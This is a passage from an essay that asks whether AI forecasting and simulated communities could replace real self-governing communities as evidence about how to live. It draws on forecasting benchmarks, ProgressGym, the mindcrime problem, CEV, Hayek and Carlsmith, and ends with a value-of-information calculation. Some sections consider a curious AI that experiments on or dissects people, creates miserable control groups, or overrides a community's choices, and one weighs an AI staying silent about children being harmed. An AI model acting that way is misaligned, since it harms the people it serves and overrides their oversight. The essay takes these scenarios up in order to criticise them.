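Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result, compared with 0.082 for always forecasting the average effect in the other papers. Astra's mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.021, compared with 0.030 for GPT-5.1, the oldest model tested, 0.035 for the average of the other papers, and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The models' ranges of likely results contained the actual result about as often as their stated confidence implied, and tended to be wider for effects that were harder to predict.

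This is strong evidence against the third premise, at least for questions that a conventional trial could answer. Vivalt asks what research adds when it only modestly changes what people could have predicted, and whether economists should attempt more ambitious projects. Similarly, in the valley, if an AI can predict the effect of a change in school hours to within a few hundredths of a standard deviation, the neighbours don't need a self-governing community to find it out.

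But a few papers accounted for much of the error, and people learn most from a real trial when the forecast is badly wrong. If an AI can tell which of its forecasts are unreliable, it might identify the communities most worth leaving alone. The models also relied on a plan, written in advance, that described the treatment, who would receive it and what the researchers would measure, and their forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plan was longer. Nobody has written such a plan for the valley, and the most important thing people learn from it may be something no researcher thought to measure.

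Results can also leak into the training data in tests like Vivalt's. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites evidence that models have information about some events after their official cutoff dates. Vivalt asked the models to flag any result they had already seen, and they flagged none in the papers she used. That makes a large leak less likely, though a model might fail to flag some results that were in its training data.

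### Simulated communities

How a community fares depends on how its members treat each other, so a simulation of the valley would need residents who interact. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and another group of colleagues put 25 simulated people in a small virtual town called Smallville. After two simulated days, the researchers checked how far news of a Valentine's Day party and a candidate for mayor had spread. They also asked the residents whom they knew. The density of the town's social network rose from 0.167 to 0.74, where 1 means everybody knows everybody. Only 1.3% of the 453 answers were made up.

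These figures show that simulated people can pass on news and make acquaintances. Smallville has no real counterpart, so the figures are not evidence that the result would match any actual town.

Later simulations are much larger. *Conditional Endorsement* lists one that tested a universal basic income on more than 10,000 simulated people, and others about vaccine hesitancy and the wider economy. Larger simulations are not necessarily more accurate. To check a simulation's predictions about a policy, researchers have to compare them with the experience of people who have lived under that policy, and where such people exist, outsiders can also learn from them directly.

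*Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023), which presents another system of this kind, warns of two faults that would matter in a long simulation. The simulated people may lose their initial diversity, and they may repeat real events from the model's training data. A model could then appear to predict the collapse of New Harmony, which is in the history books, without being any better at predicting what would happen to a community that nobody has founded. Models newer than those of 2023 may have improved, but a run of two simulated days would be too short to show it.

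### Forecasts of social events

Forecasting tournaments are a stricter test, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts come in. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. Some of its questions concern statistics such as economic data and share prices, and others come from prediction markets and similar platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

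The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so the Institute has to estimate how superforecasters would do on newer questions, and it accepts that the estimate grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters.

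*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. On market questions, ForecastBench gives each entrant the current market price, which already reflects many people's judgment. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had reliably beaten that price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A system could therefore score well mainly by staying close to other people's judgment. It would have no such help with the valley, because there is no crowd with informed opinions about a way of life that nobody has tried.

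Metaculus, another forecasting platform, has compared the best AI systems with professional human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which covers eleven Metaculus analyses up to May 2026, reports that the professionals led in all four quarterly comparisons. Then, on September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News) also reports that AI systems took the top two places.

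Luck can play a large part in a single tournament. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written while that Cup was still running, compares such placings to exhibition results. Its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Cup, so self-interest does not explain his caution. Still, the results together make it hard to argue that good human forecasters are clearly better than AI systems at ordinary questions about the next few months.

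The valley's neighbours want to know what would happen if they adopted its rules, which calls for a conditional forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports on conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

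Even a correct conditional forecast may not help the neighbours decide what to do. Suppose that only prosperous families can afford to live in large shared households. A forecaster could correctly predict that children in such households will be healthy, but a neighbour who moved her child into one might see no benefit if the other children's health came from their families' wealth. The Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they cannot do with a real community.

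### Nine centuries of moral change

Long-term forecasts are hard to test because researchers don't want to wait fifty years for the result. Alexander suggests the ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then ask it to predict them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attempted something similar for moral change in *ProgressGym*. They worry that AI systems trained on people's current preferences will reinforce current moral mistakes, so they want systems that can learn how values change.

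Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. To make stand-ins for the people of each century, they further trained a small and a large version of Llama 3, an open language model, on that century's texts. They gave each stand-in 19 scores, using about 5,100 questions on morality, values and worldviews.

In their tests, another AI moves through the nine centuries and learns from the stand-ins' preferences. One challenge is to keep up with each century's values. Another is to anticipate later values, so the AI scores higher when its own values are close to those of later centuries. In a third challenge, the AI's output influences the stand-ins, and it does well if their values end up close to the ones that history produced.

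The simplest methods only learn the current century's preferences. Other methods extrapolate the trend. In what Qiu and colleagues call second-order extrapolation, the estimate one century ahead is

next century = 2 × this century − last century

so a preference that has recently grown stronger will grow stronger again by the same amount.

The results depended on how Qiu and colleagues trained the AI. On the challenge of anticipating later values, with one standard training method, extrapolation scored 29.5 and learning only the current values, with no attempt to anticipate later ones, scored 23.3. With another training method, extrapolation scored 30.1 and learning only the current values scored 31.7, the highest score on that challenge. Qiu and colleagues call their results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive."

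The historical stand-ins are also weak. Qiu and colleagues found that they could reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and nearly all the historical text is in English. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before the historical collection, so even the thirteenth-century stand-in is built on a model already exposed to later ideas. This falls well short of the experiment Alexander has in mind.

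A better version of ProgressGym would still measure only whether an AI can predict the values people came to hold. The benchmark makes no assumption about which direction is progress, and an AI scores well by matching whatever values came next. An AI that serves idealized values has a different task, because the values people will hold in a century may not be their idealized values.

In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues ask how *novel* moral concepts, rather than stronger or weaker versions of existing ones, could emerge from this kind of learning. Better data might not solve this problem. Extrapolation can predict how a society will move up or down 19 scales, but it cannot add a new scale. Someone extrapolating the young Mill's values in 1825 would probably have predicted an even more thorough Benthamite, because Mill did not yet judge himself by the cultivation of the feelings. Qiu and colleagues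 think that AI systems able to reason about moral philosophy might overcome the problem, but they don't test this.

AI might also leave people with fewer new ideas of their own. Qiu and colleagues cite research in which using opinionated language models markedly changed people's beliefs, and a warning that heavy reliance on AI could make culture less rich. Park and colleagues' comparison of Opus 5.5 with GPT-4o doesn't show whether newer models have less of this effect, because it looked at simulated people's answers and not at what users write or think. If people who consult the same few systems become more alike, the valley will be more useful to them as a reminder that people can live differently.

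### From these tests to an untried way of life

Many of the successful forecasts concerned events or trial results that researchers could check within months. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander used a forecasting system from FutureSearch to estimate the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes it produced an estimate of 7%, with sensible reasons such as the large number of viruses that cause colds and fifty years of failed vaccine research. Nobody will know whether that was a good forecast for more than a decade, and FutureSearch will have replaced the system many times by then.

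*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) explains why skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to long-term forecasting. Forecasters improve by finding out that they were wrong, which happens too rarely on questions about the distant future. Some of their good habits may even mislead them. Expecting less change than people predict is usually wise over a month, but it can produce large errors over thirty years. Alexander mentions one encouraging study of forecasts made twenty-five years ahead, but it tested human forecasters.

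Alexander's *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that AI forecasters' main advantage is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before. This helps much less when there are few similar cases. Progress in AI may be an example. Alexander says top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated it every year, though some experts regard this as one large mistake that affected many related questions. An untried way of life could be hard to forecast for the same reason. Parts of it would have precedents, such as shared childcare or a ban on some technology, but forecasters would have little evidence about how the parts work together.

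Like the laboratory tasks on group discovery, these tests had a known score. An AI could forecast the valley's birth rate or how many young people would leave, and the valley's neighbours could check the forecast. But none of the tests required an AI to judge whether the people who stayed were living well.

These tests measure systems that existed between 2023 and 2026, so they don't set a limit on what a superintelligence could do. Forecasters who were clearly ahead in 2025 had trouble staying ahead a year later. A much more capable AI might learn to make accurate conditional forecasts over decades and to recognize moral ideas that nobody has had yet. Whether some things are impossible for any predictor to work out in advance is a separate, philosophical question.

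An AI's skill at short-term forecasts is weak evidence about its skill at long-term ones. People deciding how far to believe the AI could ask it to write a sealed forecast of how the valley will fare over the next thirty years, then open it when the time is up. They could judge the AI by that record, provided that it had left the valley alone in the meantime.

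## Whether extrapolation could replace real lives as evidence

Suppose the neighbours open the sealed forecast after thirty years and find that the AI was right about nearly everything, including an inheritance quarrel that nobody in the valley expected. They would have good reason to believe its next forecast, and someone would surely ask why the valley should spend another thirty years living out what the AI can predict in an afternoon. No existing system has shown that it can forecast this accurately. But the third premise has to hold for an AI far more capable than any that exists, so it matters what such an AI could learn by extrapolation alone, and with what drawbacks.

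### What the extrapolation already includes

An AI that modelled each person thinking alone would miss whatever people learn by living together. Yudkowsky's definition of CEV avoids this by including the words "had grown up farther together". He explains that the AI should not extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell. It has to model people influencing each other, partly for realism and partly because some social forces make people nicer.

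When a reader asked how extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky said it should approximate what you would believe after being given new knowledge, thinking for a year, and growing up for fifty years. Fifty years is also as long as outsiders might watch the valley. He also wants the AI to look far enough ahead to see which ordinary practices people will one day regard with horror, as they now regard slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. An AI that could do this might know much of what the valley could teach its neighbours about schooling before anyone there had opened a school.

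Yudkowsky doesn't promise that an AI could do all this. He thinks social interaction is probably too complicated to predict in detail, though no more so than one person's mind. He therefore wants the AI to extrapolate what it can and calculate the range of possible outcomes for the rest. Whether you will want a banana tomorrow might depend on quantum events, on facts the AI hasn't found out, or on a calculation too long to finish. A more capable AI could reduce the uncertainty from missing facts and long calculations, but not from quantum events. The possible outcomes could also differ greatly. He imagines educating Fred, a hunter-gatherer, until Fred can write the code for a benevolent AI, and says that Freds on different branches of a quantum universe would probably write different AIs.

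Two valleys that began exactly alike might likewise have little in common after fifty years. Only a real trial would show which way a particular valley went, but its neighbours mainly want to know what usually happens under its rules. If an AI could accurately simulate the valley a thousand times, and the rule for sharing farm work kept the peace in nine hundred of those runs, the neighbours would learn more from that than from one real valley where the rule happened to fail. A single real trial is therefore less informative than the simulations when outcomes vary by chance, but it can help when they vary because the AI lacks facts that watching the valley may supply.

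Spread also gives the AI a reason to hold back that has nothing to do with learning. Yudkowsky supposes there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons no one alive could understand. He doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same rule, an AI might protect the valley because humanity could come to want what it has. Yudkowsky soon had second thoughts about building such rules into the AI's first version, and came to see them as features of a pleasant place to live that people might or might not choose. An AI could also keep some options open without a living community by saving seeds, recordings and written rules, though people would find it hard to restart a way of life from these alone.

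### Answers that people have to work out for themselves

An AI that followed Yudkowsky's plan closely might never find out what we could learn from the valley. He guesses that people would want the AI to give civilization emergency first aid and leave them to decide their own future. He thinks the AI would need only a rough picture of what most people would agree on for that. It might know that nearly everyone would want it to stop an engineered plague, without knowing whether children do better in large households.

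Even if the AI knew the answer, it might not tell anyone. Yudkowsky guesses that an AI would hurt people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning. He wants people to invent their own philosophies because the extrapolation depends on modelling how they gradually work through moral questions. He warns that nobody can get an answer by asking their own volition "if that is the only answering procedure we know", because the AI would find only that people settle such questions by asking it.

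This is the best argument in his paper for keeping experiments in living. People in the valley would still settle questions by arguing, trying things and living with the results, so the AI would have something to extrapolate. But the AI might avoid the circularity in other ways. It could extrapolate from people as they were before they began consulting it, or from a version of them who never had the chance. Over time, that starting point would resemble the people the AI was serving less and less, which is a real drawback but perhaps a tolerable one. The argument also doesn't require separate communities, since people anywhere could keep the habit of working things out for themselves if they didn't take every hard question to the AI.

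Silence would also be hard to defend in some cases. Suppose the AI knows that one of the valley's rules is stunting its children, but keeps quiet so that the neighbours can discover this for themselves. The children would go on being harmed while the neighbours learned how to investigate moral questions. Silence seems much more reasonable on questions such as how much of one's life to give to family, where a mistake does less damage and people may care about reaching the answer themselves.

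### Simulated residents who might be people

An AI trying to predict what the valley would show would need a good model of it, and better predictions generally need more detail. In *Mindcrime*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an aeroplane. A very rough model might include only its mass, engine power and approximate shape, but a model good enough for engineering has to include the air flowing over the wings and the forces on the fan blades. As the predictions improve, the calculation may become more like the flight itself, and a model of a person could similarly become more like the person. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), he warns that an AI told to model the world around it may form models of people that are themselves people, though not necessarily the people being modelled.

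The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the wrong an AI could do in this way. It could commit one without affecting anything outside its own hardware, by creating conscious people to see how they got on and deleting them once it had its answer.

If the AI simulates each of the valley's residents as a short list of preferences, it hurts nobody, but the simulation contains only what the AI thought to put in. Simple models can still surprise their makers, as when a few rules about driving produce a traffic jam, but they are much less likely to produce a new idea about what matters. Popper and Hänni had the same worry about thought experiments, in which mercy never comes up if nobody thought it relevant. If the AI instead simulates the residents in enough detail for them to have such ideas, they may be people. In that case, the evidence would still come from real lives, including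 the childhoods and failed marriages of people who never agreed to take part and could not leave. A thousand simulations of a valley of 3,000 would involve at least three million such people, and the AI would learn most about failure from the runs in which they fared worst.

The dilemma depends on the claim that a computation can be a person, which some philosophers deny. If they are right, the AI can simulate the valley in any amount of detail without wronging anyone, which seriously weakens the third premise. But the AI would need to be very sure of this before it simulated three million lives in detail. Yudkowsky has proposed looking for a test that returns either "not a person" or "don't know", so that the AI runs only programs the test has cleared as "not a person". It is easy to clear simple programs, but hard to find a test that also clears a program good enough to model human beings,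 and he has been pessimistic about finding one in time.

Yudkowsky accepts that a ban on conscious simulations may limit how accurately the AI can predict individuals. He also worries that the ban might bias the extrapolation or prevent it from starting. What counts as a conscious simulation is a moral question, and the AI might be unable to work out how people would answer it without first running simulations that could be conscious.

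The AI might try to escape the dilemma by predicting only totals and averages. Yudkowsky imagines it being 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing with some proposition, without knowing what any one of them would think. Similar estimates would answer many of the neighbours' questions, such as how many of the valley's children would die young. They would be less useful for the discoveries Mill cared about, because those begin with a few unusual people who barely affect an average. The AI might also still create a person even if it worked only with ranges of people. As Arbital points out, an efficient model might represent a range of possible humans and never one exact human, yet still contain enough person-like computation to be conscious.

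Alternatively, the AI could ask for volunteers. Suppose scanning a brain in enough detail becomes possible, and some adults agree to let copies of themselves live in a simulated valley. If the simulation ran a hundred times faster than ordinary life, fifty years there would take six months. That could be much better than waiting, and the people copied would have consented. But a copy might change its mind after ten years, and nobody can consent for the children the copies would raise. To treat everyone properly, the AI would have to let them leave, complain and change their rules. It would then be running a protected zone on a computer. The copies would be people who had actually adopted a way of life, so this would be a faster experiment in living, and its evidence would still come from real lives.

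An extrapolation might also be detailed enough to be useful without being detailed enough to contain a conscious person. Engineers can predict how an aeroplane will fly without following every molecule of air. Arbital doubts that this approach is reliable for minds, because an AI could treat some parts of a mind abstractly and still compute the rest in enough detail to make it conscious. It is also hard to know what to leave out. Engineers can ignore individual molecules because they already know which details don't affect the flight, but people often learn which details of a new way of life matter only by trying it. A model that left out the valley's church, for instance, might get the rule for sharing farm work wrong.

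A superintelligence might find a safe level of detail for many questions, and it would probably find one sooner for grain storage than for marriage. So simulation may still be useful despite the dilemma, but the moral problem is most serious where the lesson depends on what particular people would think and feel in circumstances that nobody has faced.

### Knowledge that appears only when people choose

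The economist Friedrich Hayek gave another reason to doubt that anyone could work out in advance what free people would do. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among individuals. A shipping agent may know which steamer is about to sail half empty. He thought no central office could collect all such facts in time, but that prices let people benefit from each other's knowledge without sharing it directly. He later described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. On this view, a resident of the valley may not know which chores she would swap for a free day at harvest until somebody offers her the swap.

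Scattered knowledge is a much smaller obstacle for an AI that can observe every field and model every resident than it was for a planning office in 1945. Hayek's argument, like Mill's, depends on ignorance. He accepted in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that there would be little case for liberty if people could know everything, including what they would want in future. The AI would still lack knowledge that nobody has until she faces the choice. To get it without the choice, the AI would have to model the resident closely enough to see what she does, which again raises the question of whether the model is a person. So Hayek's argument helps to explain why a coarse simulation might fail, but it doesn't separately limit what a detailed one could reveal.

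The residents may also not know why their own customs work. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, cite evidence that foragers may not know this even about the skills they need to survive. People struggle to tell which of their society's rules are essential to cooperation and which are "silly", because breaking either kind brings the same punishment. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, conclude that culture develops at least partly through something other than rational conversation.

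If they are right, an AI that modeled customs from what residents say about them would copy the residents' mistakes. It would learn more by watching what happened after somebody broke a rule. But a superintelligence could perhaps see why a custom works even when the people who follow it can't, as a chemist can explain a traditional way of preparing food. Real communities therefore matter most here as a source of practices that no designer would have thought of, since the AI may well understand an existing practice better than the residents do.

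### Values that people make by deciding

So far, the AI has been trying to discover people's idealized values, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is always something definite to discover. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he examines the view that a thing is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of her would value it. The main difficulty he finds is deciding which idealized version counts.

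Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and can't explain why in terms the present Joe could understand. Present Joe would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has turned into an alien, and he isn't sure the question has an answer.

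More ordinary cases raise the same problem. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would regard it as close to brainwashing before she read it, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. The order in which she reads books or meets people might also decide which values she ends up with. She could pick the method of idealization she prefers now, but she may be torn about that too. Picking a method her idealized self would approve of does not help either, because a person brainwashed into loving paperclips might approve of the brainwashing.

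Carlsmith concludes that people sometimes have to create their values by choosing. Suppose the AI predicts that a girl in the valley would leave if she spent a year reading in a city library, but would stay if she first spent ten years helping to raise her brothers. Both predictions could be accurate. On Carlsmith's view, they still wouldn't determine whether she ought to live by the values of the woman who leaves or the woman who stays, and the AI couldn't justify moving her to the city by saying that she really wanted to go.

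This gives the residents a strong reason to make their own decisions, but it doesn't obviously help the neighbours. If the girl makes her values by deciding to stay, she has not discovered anything that a neighbour's daughter, who has her own choice to make, must accept. The neighbour's daughter might still find the girl's life useful, in the way that Carlsmith uses his hypothetical selves as advisers he is free to ignore. He imagines one of them as a ghost who can visit any time or place, copy itself, build a whole civilization and then report on what it values. An actual woman who chose to stay in the valley and can describe what followed would be a more limited adviser, but easier to understand. A simulated woman could do the same, provided the AI could create her without wronging her.

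Carlsmith also allows that a person's possible idealized selves may agree on a great deal. He doubts, for example, that many of his would want to eat as many bricks as possible. If every plausible idealization of the residents would reject a practice, such as binding children's feet, the AI can call the practice a mistake without knowing which idealization is right. Carlsmith would reply that people may reject all their idealized selves. But he admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice could be more than arbitrary, and a parent who made it would also be choosing for her child.

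### Disagreement that more thought would not end

Leibo and colleagues raise a problem about whole societies similar to the one Carlsmith finds within a single person. They think that much work on AI safety, including Yudkowsky's, rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They instead treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together despite it.

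Leibo and colleagues offer fairness as an example. Different cultures take it to mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort, or respect for rank, and each meaning leads to different rules about work and property. They think the evidence shows that such disagreements persist when people get more education, information and time to think.

That evidence comes from actual people, though, and it can't settle what they would believe if they knew and understood vastly more. It is also weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than against someone who expects complete agreement, because he allows that the AI may find nothing that humanity can be said to want, and he forbids it to force an answer if so. But he gives little evidence that people would converge. One of his reasons is that hatreds cancel out when each side hates the other, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin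 Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. That is a hope about human nature, and he is similarly cautious about the whole proposal. Leibo and colleagues recognize that the more careful versions of CEV admit great uncertainty, but they object that all of them still give a hypothetical agreement authority over what people say they want.

If people's idealized values permanently disagree, the AI has no single answer with which to correct the valley, and the valley has none to give its neighbours. A neighbour who thinks fairness means rewarding effort won't count it as a success when the valley shares its harvest equally and everyone is content. The case for learning from the valley is therefore strongest when idealized values partly agree. If they agreed on nothing, nobody outside could use what the valley found, and if they agreed completely, a sufficiently capable AI might be able to work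 out the answer without the valley.

Some lessons could pass between people who agree on very little. Leibo and colleagues say that societies hold together because of practical arrangements such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which people developed by trial and error and can study rigorously. As Muldoon's account suggests, neighbours who share none of the valley's religion could still use its method of settling disputes. But the valley's residents think alike, so they get little practice at living with deep disagreement. The neighbours might learn more from a mixed town, or from how the valley's residents deal with them.

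Leibo and colleagues also want communities to shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within limits set by the wider society, and they want to divide authority over AI among many overlapping bodies. Both proposals would suit a protected zone. But their reason is that people who feel alien rules have been imposed on them may resist, and the conflict could spread. This reason would apply even if nobody could learn anything from the valley.

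### What an AI that wanted only knowledge would do

In 2023, Elon Musk said his new company, xAI, would try to make AI safe by making it as curious as possible. He expected a curious AI to be on humanity's side because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. This closely resembles the argument for protecting the valley, except that the AI does the learning. Scott Alexander's reply, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), makes the strongest case that an AI that has a use for information would still have little reason to keep people free and flourishing.

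Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this rarely ends well for the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Studying an intact society might also be less efficient than dissecting a few thousand people, learning the basic principles and simulating the rest. If coarse simulations took less computing power, the AI might use simulated people as simple as the residents of the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic.

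An idealized-value AI would care about people, so it would not dissect anyone or create a miserable control group. But then its concern for people would protect them, not its interest in information. Alexander's point about efficiency still applies without the cruelty. A self-governing valley is a badly designed experiment, because the people who live there differ from those who don't, and they may change several rules at once, as Owen did at New Lanark. An AI that wanted knowledge for the neighbours might prefer to recruit volunteers, assign them by lot to villages with different rules, and compare the results. Such a trial would be respectful, and on many questions it would teach the neighbours more than the valley would.

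An experiment with volunteers would still have a weakness, since people who join for a few years may not live as the valley's residents do. The AI could ask volunteers to commit for life, but it would then have founded a second community like the valley's, and it would have the same reasons to respect its residents' choices.

Alexander more directly describes an AI that could make real trials unnecessary for moral questions. He worries that giving AI systems exactly our current values would stop moral progress, and he dreams of a superintelligent moral reasoner instead. He thinks people came to reject slavery because they held mostly good principles, such as kindness and freedom, and noticed that slavery contradicted them. A better reasoner might notice such contradictions much sooner. Condorcet proposed a very slow emancipation despite his principles, but Anderson blames his bias, which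 an AI might not share.

One part of Alexander's dream does depend on experience. As one possible standard for the AI, he suggests what Dostoevsky, Martin Luther King, Mother Teresa and Peter Singer would jointly think if they were superintelligent and unbiased and had had every possible human experience. Nobody has had some of those experiences yet, so the AI would have to either simulate lives in enough detail to risk creating people or wait for somebody to live them. If the four still disagreed, Alexander would have the AI take whichever view left people most free to make their own decisions, which might protect the valley whether or not anyone learned from it. He also thinks starting with such a plan would be a mistake, because its designers would get it wrong.

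Alexander's other objection to Musk is that curiosity runs out. He says scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, and once they had seen it, they went back to measuring how long rats would struggle before drowning. An idealized-value AI would not start harming the valley's residents, but it might also reach a point where another decade of watching added almost nothing. Even then, the neighbours' grandchildren would have to learn the lesson for themselves, and Mill thought that people forget the reasons for their practices when nobody around them lives differently. Good records and visits to other communities could partly meet that need. How long the valley stayed informative would depend largely on whether its residents kept revising their rules and so produced evidence that neither the AI nor the neighbours had seen. If the elders kept everything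 as their grandparents left it, the neighbours might learn most of what they could within a generation or two.

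## How much protection the value of information would justify

The longer the neighbours have watched the valley, the less they are likely to learn from another thirty years. An AI that protected the valley for the neighbours' sake would have to judge whether what they might still learn was worth what the residents were giving up. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. Some invented numbers illustrate how large this gain can be, and how much of it disappears once the AI has run a good simulation.

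### A trial of way B

Suppose that one billion people live in way A, which an AI that serves idealized values judges to be worth 100 units per person per year. Nobody has tried way B. The AI thinks there is a 5% chance that B is worth 110 units and a 95% chance that it is worth 90. One million other people, who would otherwise live in way A, want to try B for a year, and everyone will learn from their trial what B is worth.

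On average, B is worth 0.05 × 110 + 0.95 × 90 = 91 units, or 9 fewer than A. The trial therefore has an expected cost of 9 million units, which falls on the people who try B. Without the trial, the outsiders would stay with A. With it, they could switch if B proved better, and each would then gain 10 units a year. The expected gain for each later year is

0.05 × 10 × 1,000 million = 500 million units

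so the trial repays its cost in about a week, although it will probably leave a million people worse off.

Now suppose that the AI simulates B first, and that the simulation is right 90% of the time, whether B is really better or really worse. It predicts that B is worse. That could happen because B is better and the simulation is wrong, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or because B is worse and the simulation is right, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. By Bayes' rule,

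chance that B is better = 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.855) = 0.58%

and the expected gain falls to about 58 million units a year. More accurate simulations reduce it much further.

| Accuracy of a simulation that predicts B is worse | Chance that B is better | Cost of the trial (units) | Gain per later year (units) | Time to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 5% | 9 million | 500 million | 1 week |
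| 90% | 0.58% | 9.9 million | 58 million | 2 months |
| 99% | 0.053% | 10 million | 5.3 million | 2 years |
| 99.99% | 0.00053% | 10 million | 0.05 million | 190 years |

If the 90% simulation had instead predicted that B was better, the chance that B is better would have risen to 32%. The outsiders still shouldn't switch without a trial, since B would be worth only about 96 units on average, but a trial would now be worth about 3,200 million units a year. So the value of information gives the AI a strong reason to allow ways of life that it is unsure about. That reason is much weaker in the hard case for CEV, where the AI is confident that the residents' idealized wishes go against the way they live.

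### What the sum takes for granted

The result depends heavily on the size of the community. If the valley has 3,000 residents and each loses 10 units a year for thirty years, they lose 900,000 units in total. Even if a 99.99% simulation had predicted failure, the outsiders' gains would make up for that loss in about 17 years. But this assumes that 3,000 people can show what a way of life would be worth to 1,000 million, and that everyone would switch if the trial succeeded. People often don't switch, as when American slaveholders ignored emancipation elsewhere. If only one outsider in a hundred would switch, making up for the loss would take about 1,700 years.

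It also assumes that the lesson stays true. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the finding about B stops holding. After a 99.99% simulation, the million-person trial would then gain only about 5 million units in total, however long people waited, which is half of what was lost by running it.

The most doubtful assumption is the single scale of worth. If B is worth 110 units to 2% of people and 90 to everyone else, a simulation that compares averages will correctly predict that B is worse on average. Yet 20 million outsiders would be better off in B, and together they could gain 200 million units a year if a trial helped them recognize this. The AI might also find them by simulating each person, but the example still shows that an accurate verdict on B as a whole can leave a lot to learn.

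The AI also has to choose the units. A devout resident might give B 110 and A 60, because she thinks a life without daily prayer is hardly worth having. The AI can't put her valley and a secular city on one scale without first deciding how much prayer matters, which is one of the things the neighbours hoped to learn. Mill's breakdown changed the scale on which he judged a life. The sum leaves out discoveries like that, so it may understate the value of the trials Mill cared about most. But the AI can't simply add a large number for unknown discoveries, because it could add the same number for any trial.

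### Few, new and temporary trials

The value of information alone would justify far less protection than Mill wanted. In the example, once one community has shown what B is worth, a second that lives the same way adds no information. In practice, a second community would help outsiders tell whether the first one's results came from its rules or from luck, but a tenth would usually add much less than the second.

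This argument also justifies more protection for new ways of life than for old ones. Outsiders can read about a custom that people have followed and described for three hundred years, so they may have little left to learn from a traditional community. They would learn more from it if its surroundings changed. For instance, nobody knows how a strict farming community would fare once machines had made most work unnecessary everywhere else.

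The protection also lasts only until the results are clear. If B turns out worse, the outsiders learn not to adopt it, and the AI loses this reason to leave the residents alone. If B turns out better, the outsiders adopt it, and the community no longer lives differently. The residents would therefore have a good reason to keep their results unclear, perhaps by changing the rules whenever an answer was near or by refusing to let anyone count the unhappy marriages. The AI could avoid this by promising to protect them for a fixed term whatever the results, but it would sometimes have to protect them for longer than the information justified.

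### Trials that people choose and trials that a planner assigns

The sum, like Keller and colleagues' cutoff formula, is the same whether the AI orders people into way B or asks for volunteers. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, that overriding a community's current preferences would destroy the knowledge it produces. If the AI closes the valley but sets up the valley's rules elsewhere, outsiders may still learn how the rules work.

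A planner could even pick the most informative rules, which communities left to themselves may not do, but some knowledge would still be lost. People forced to follow the valley's rule for sharing farm work would probably shirk, so outsiders would learn only how the rule works among people who resent it. An assigned trial would also have to follow some plan, while the valley's residents can drop a rule that isn't working and try something no planner had listed. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for customs that need willing participants and for communities that keep inventing new ones, and much less plausible for school hours or crop rotation.

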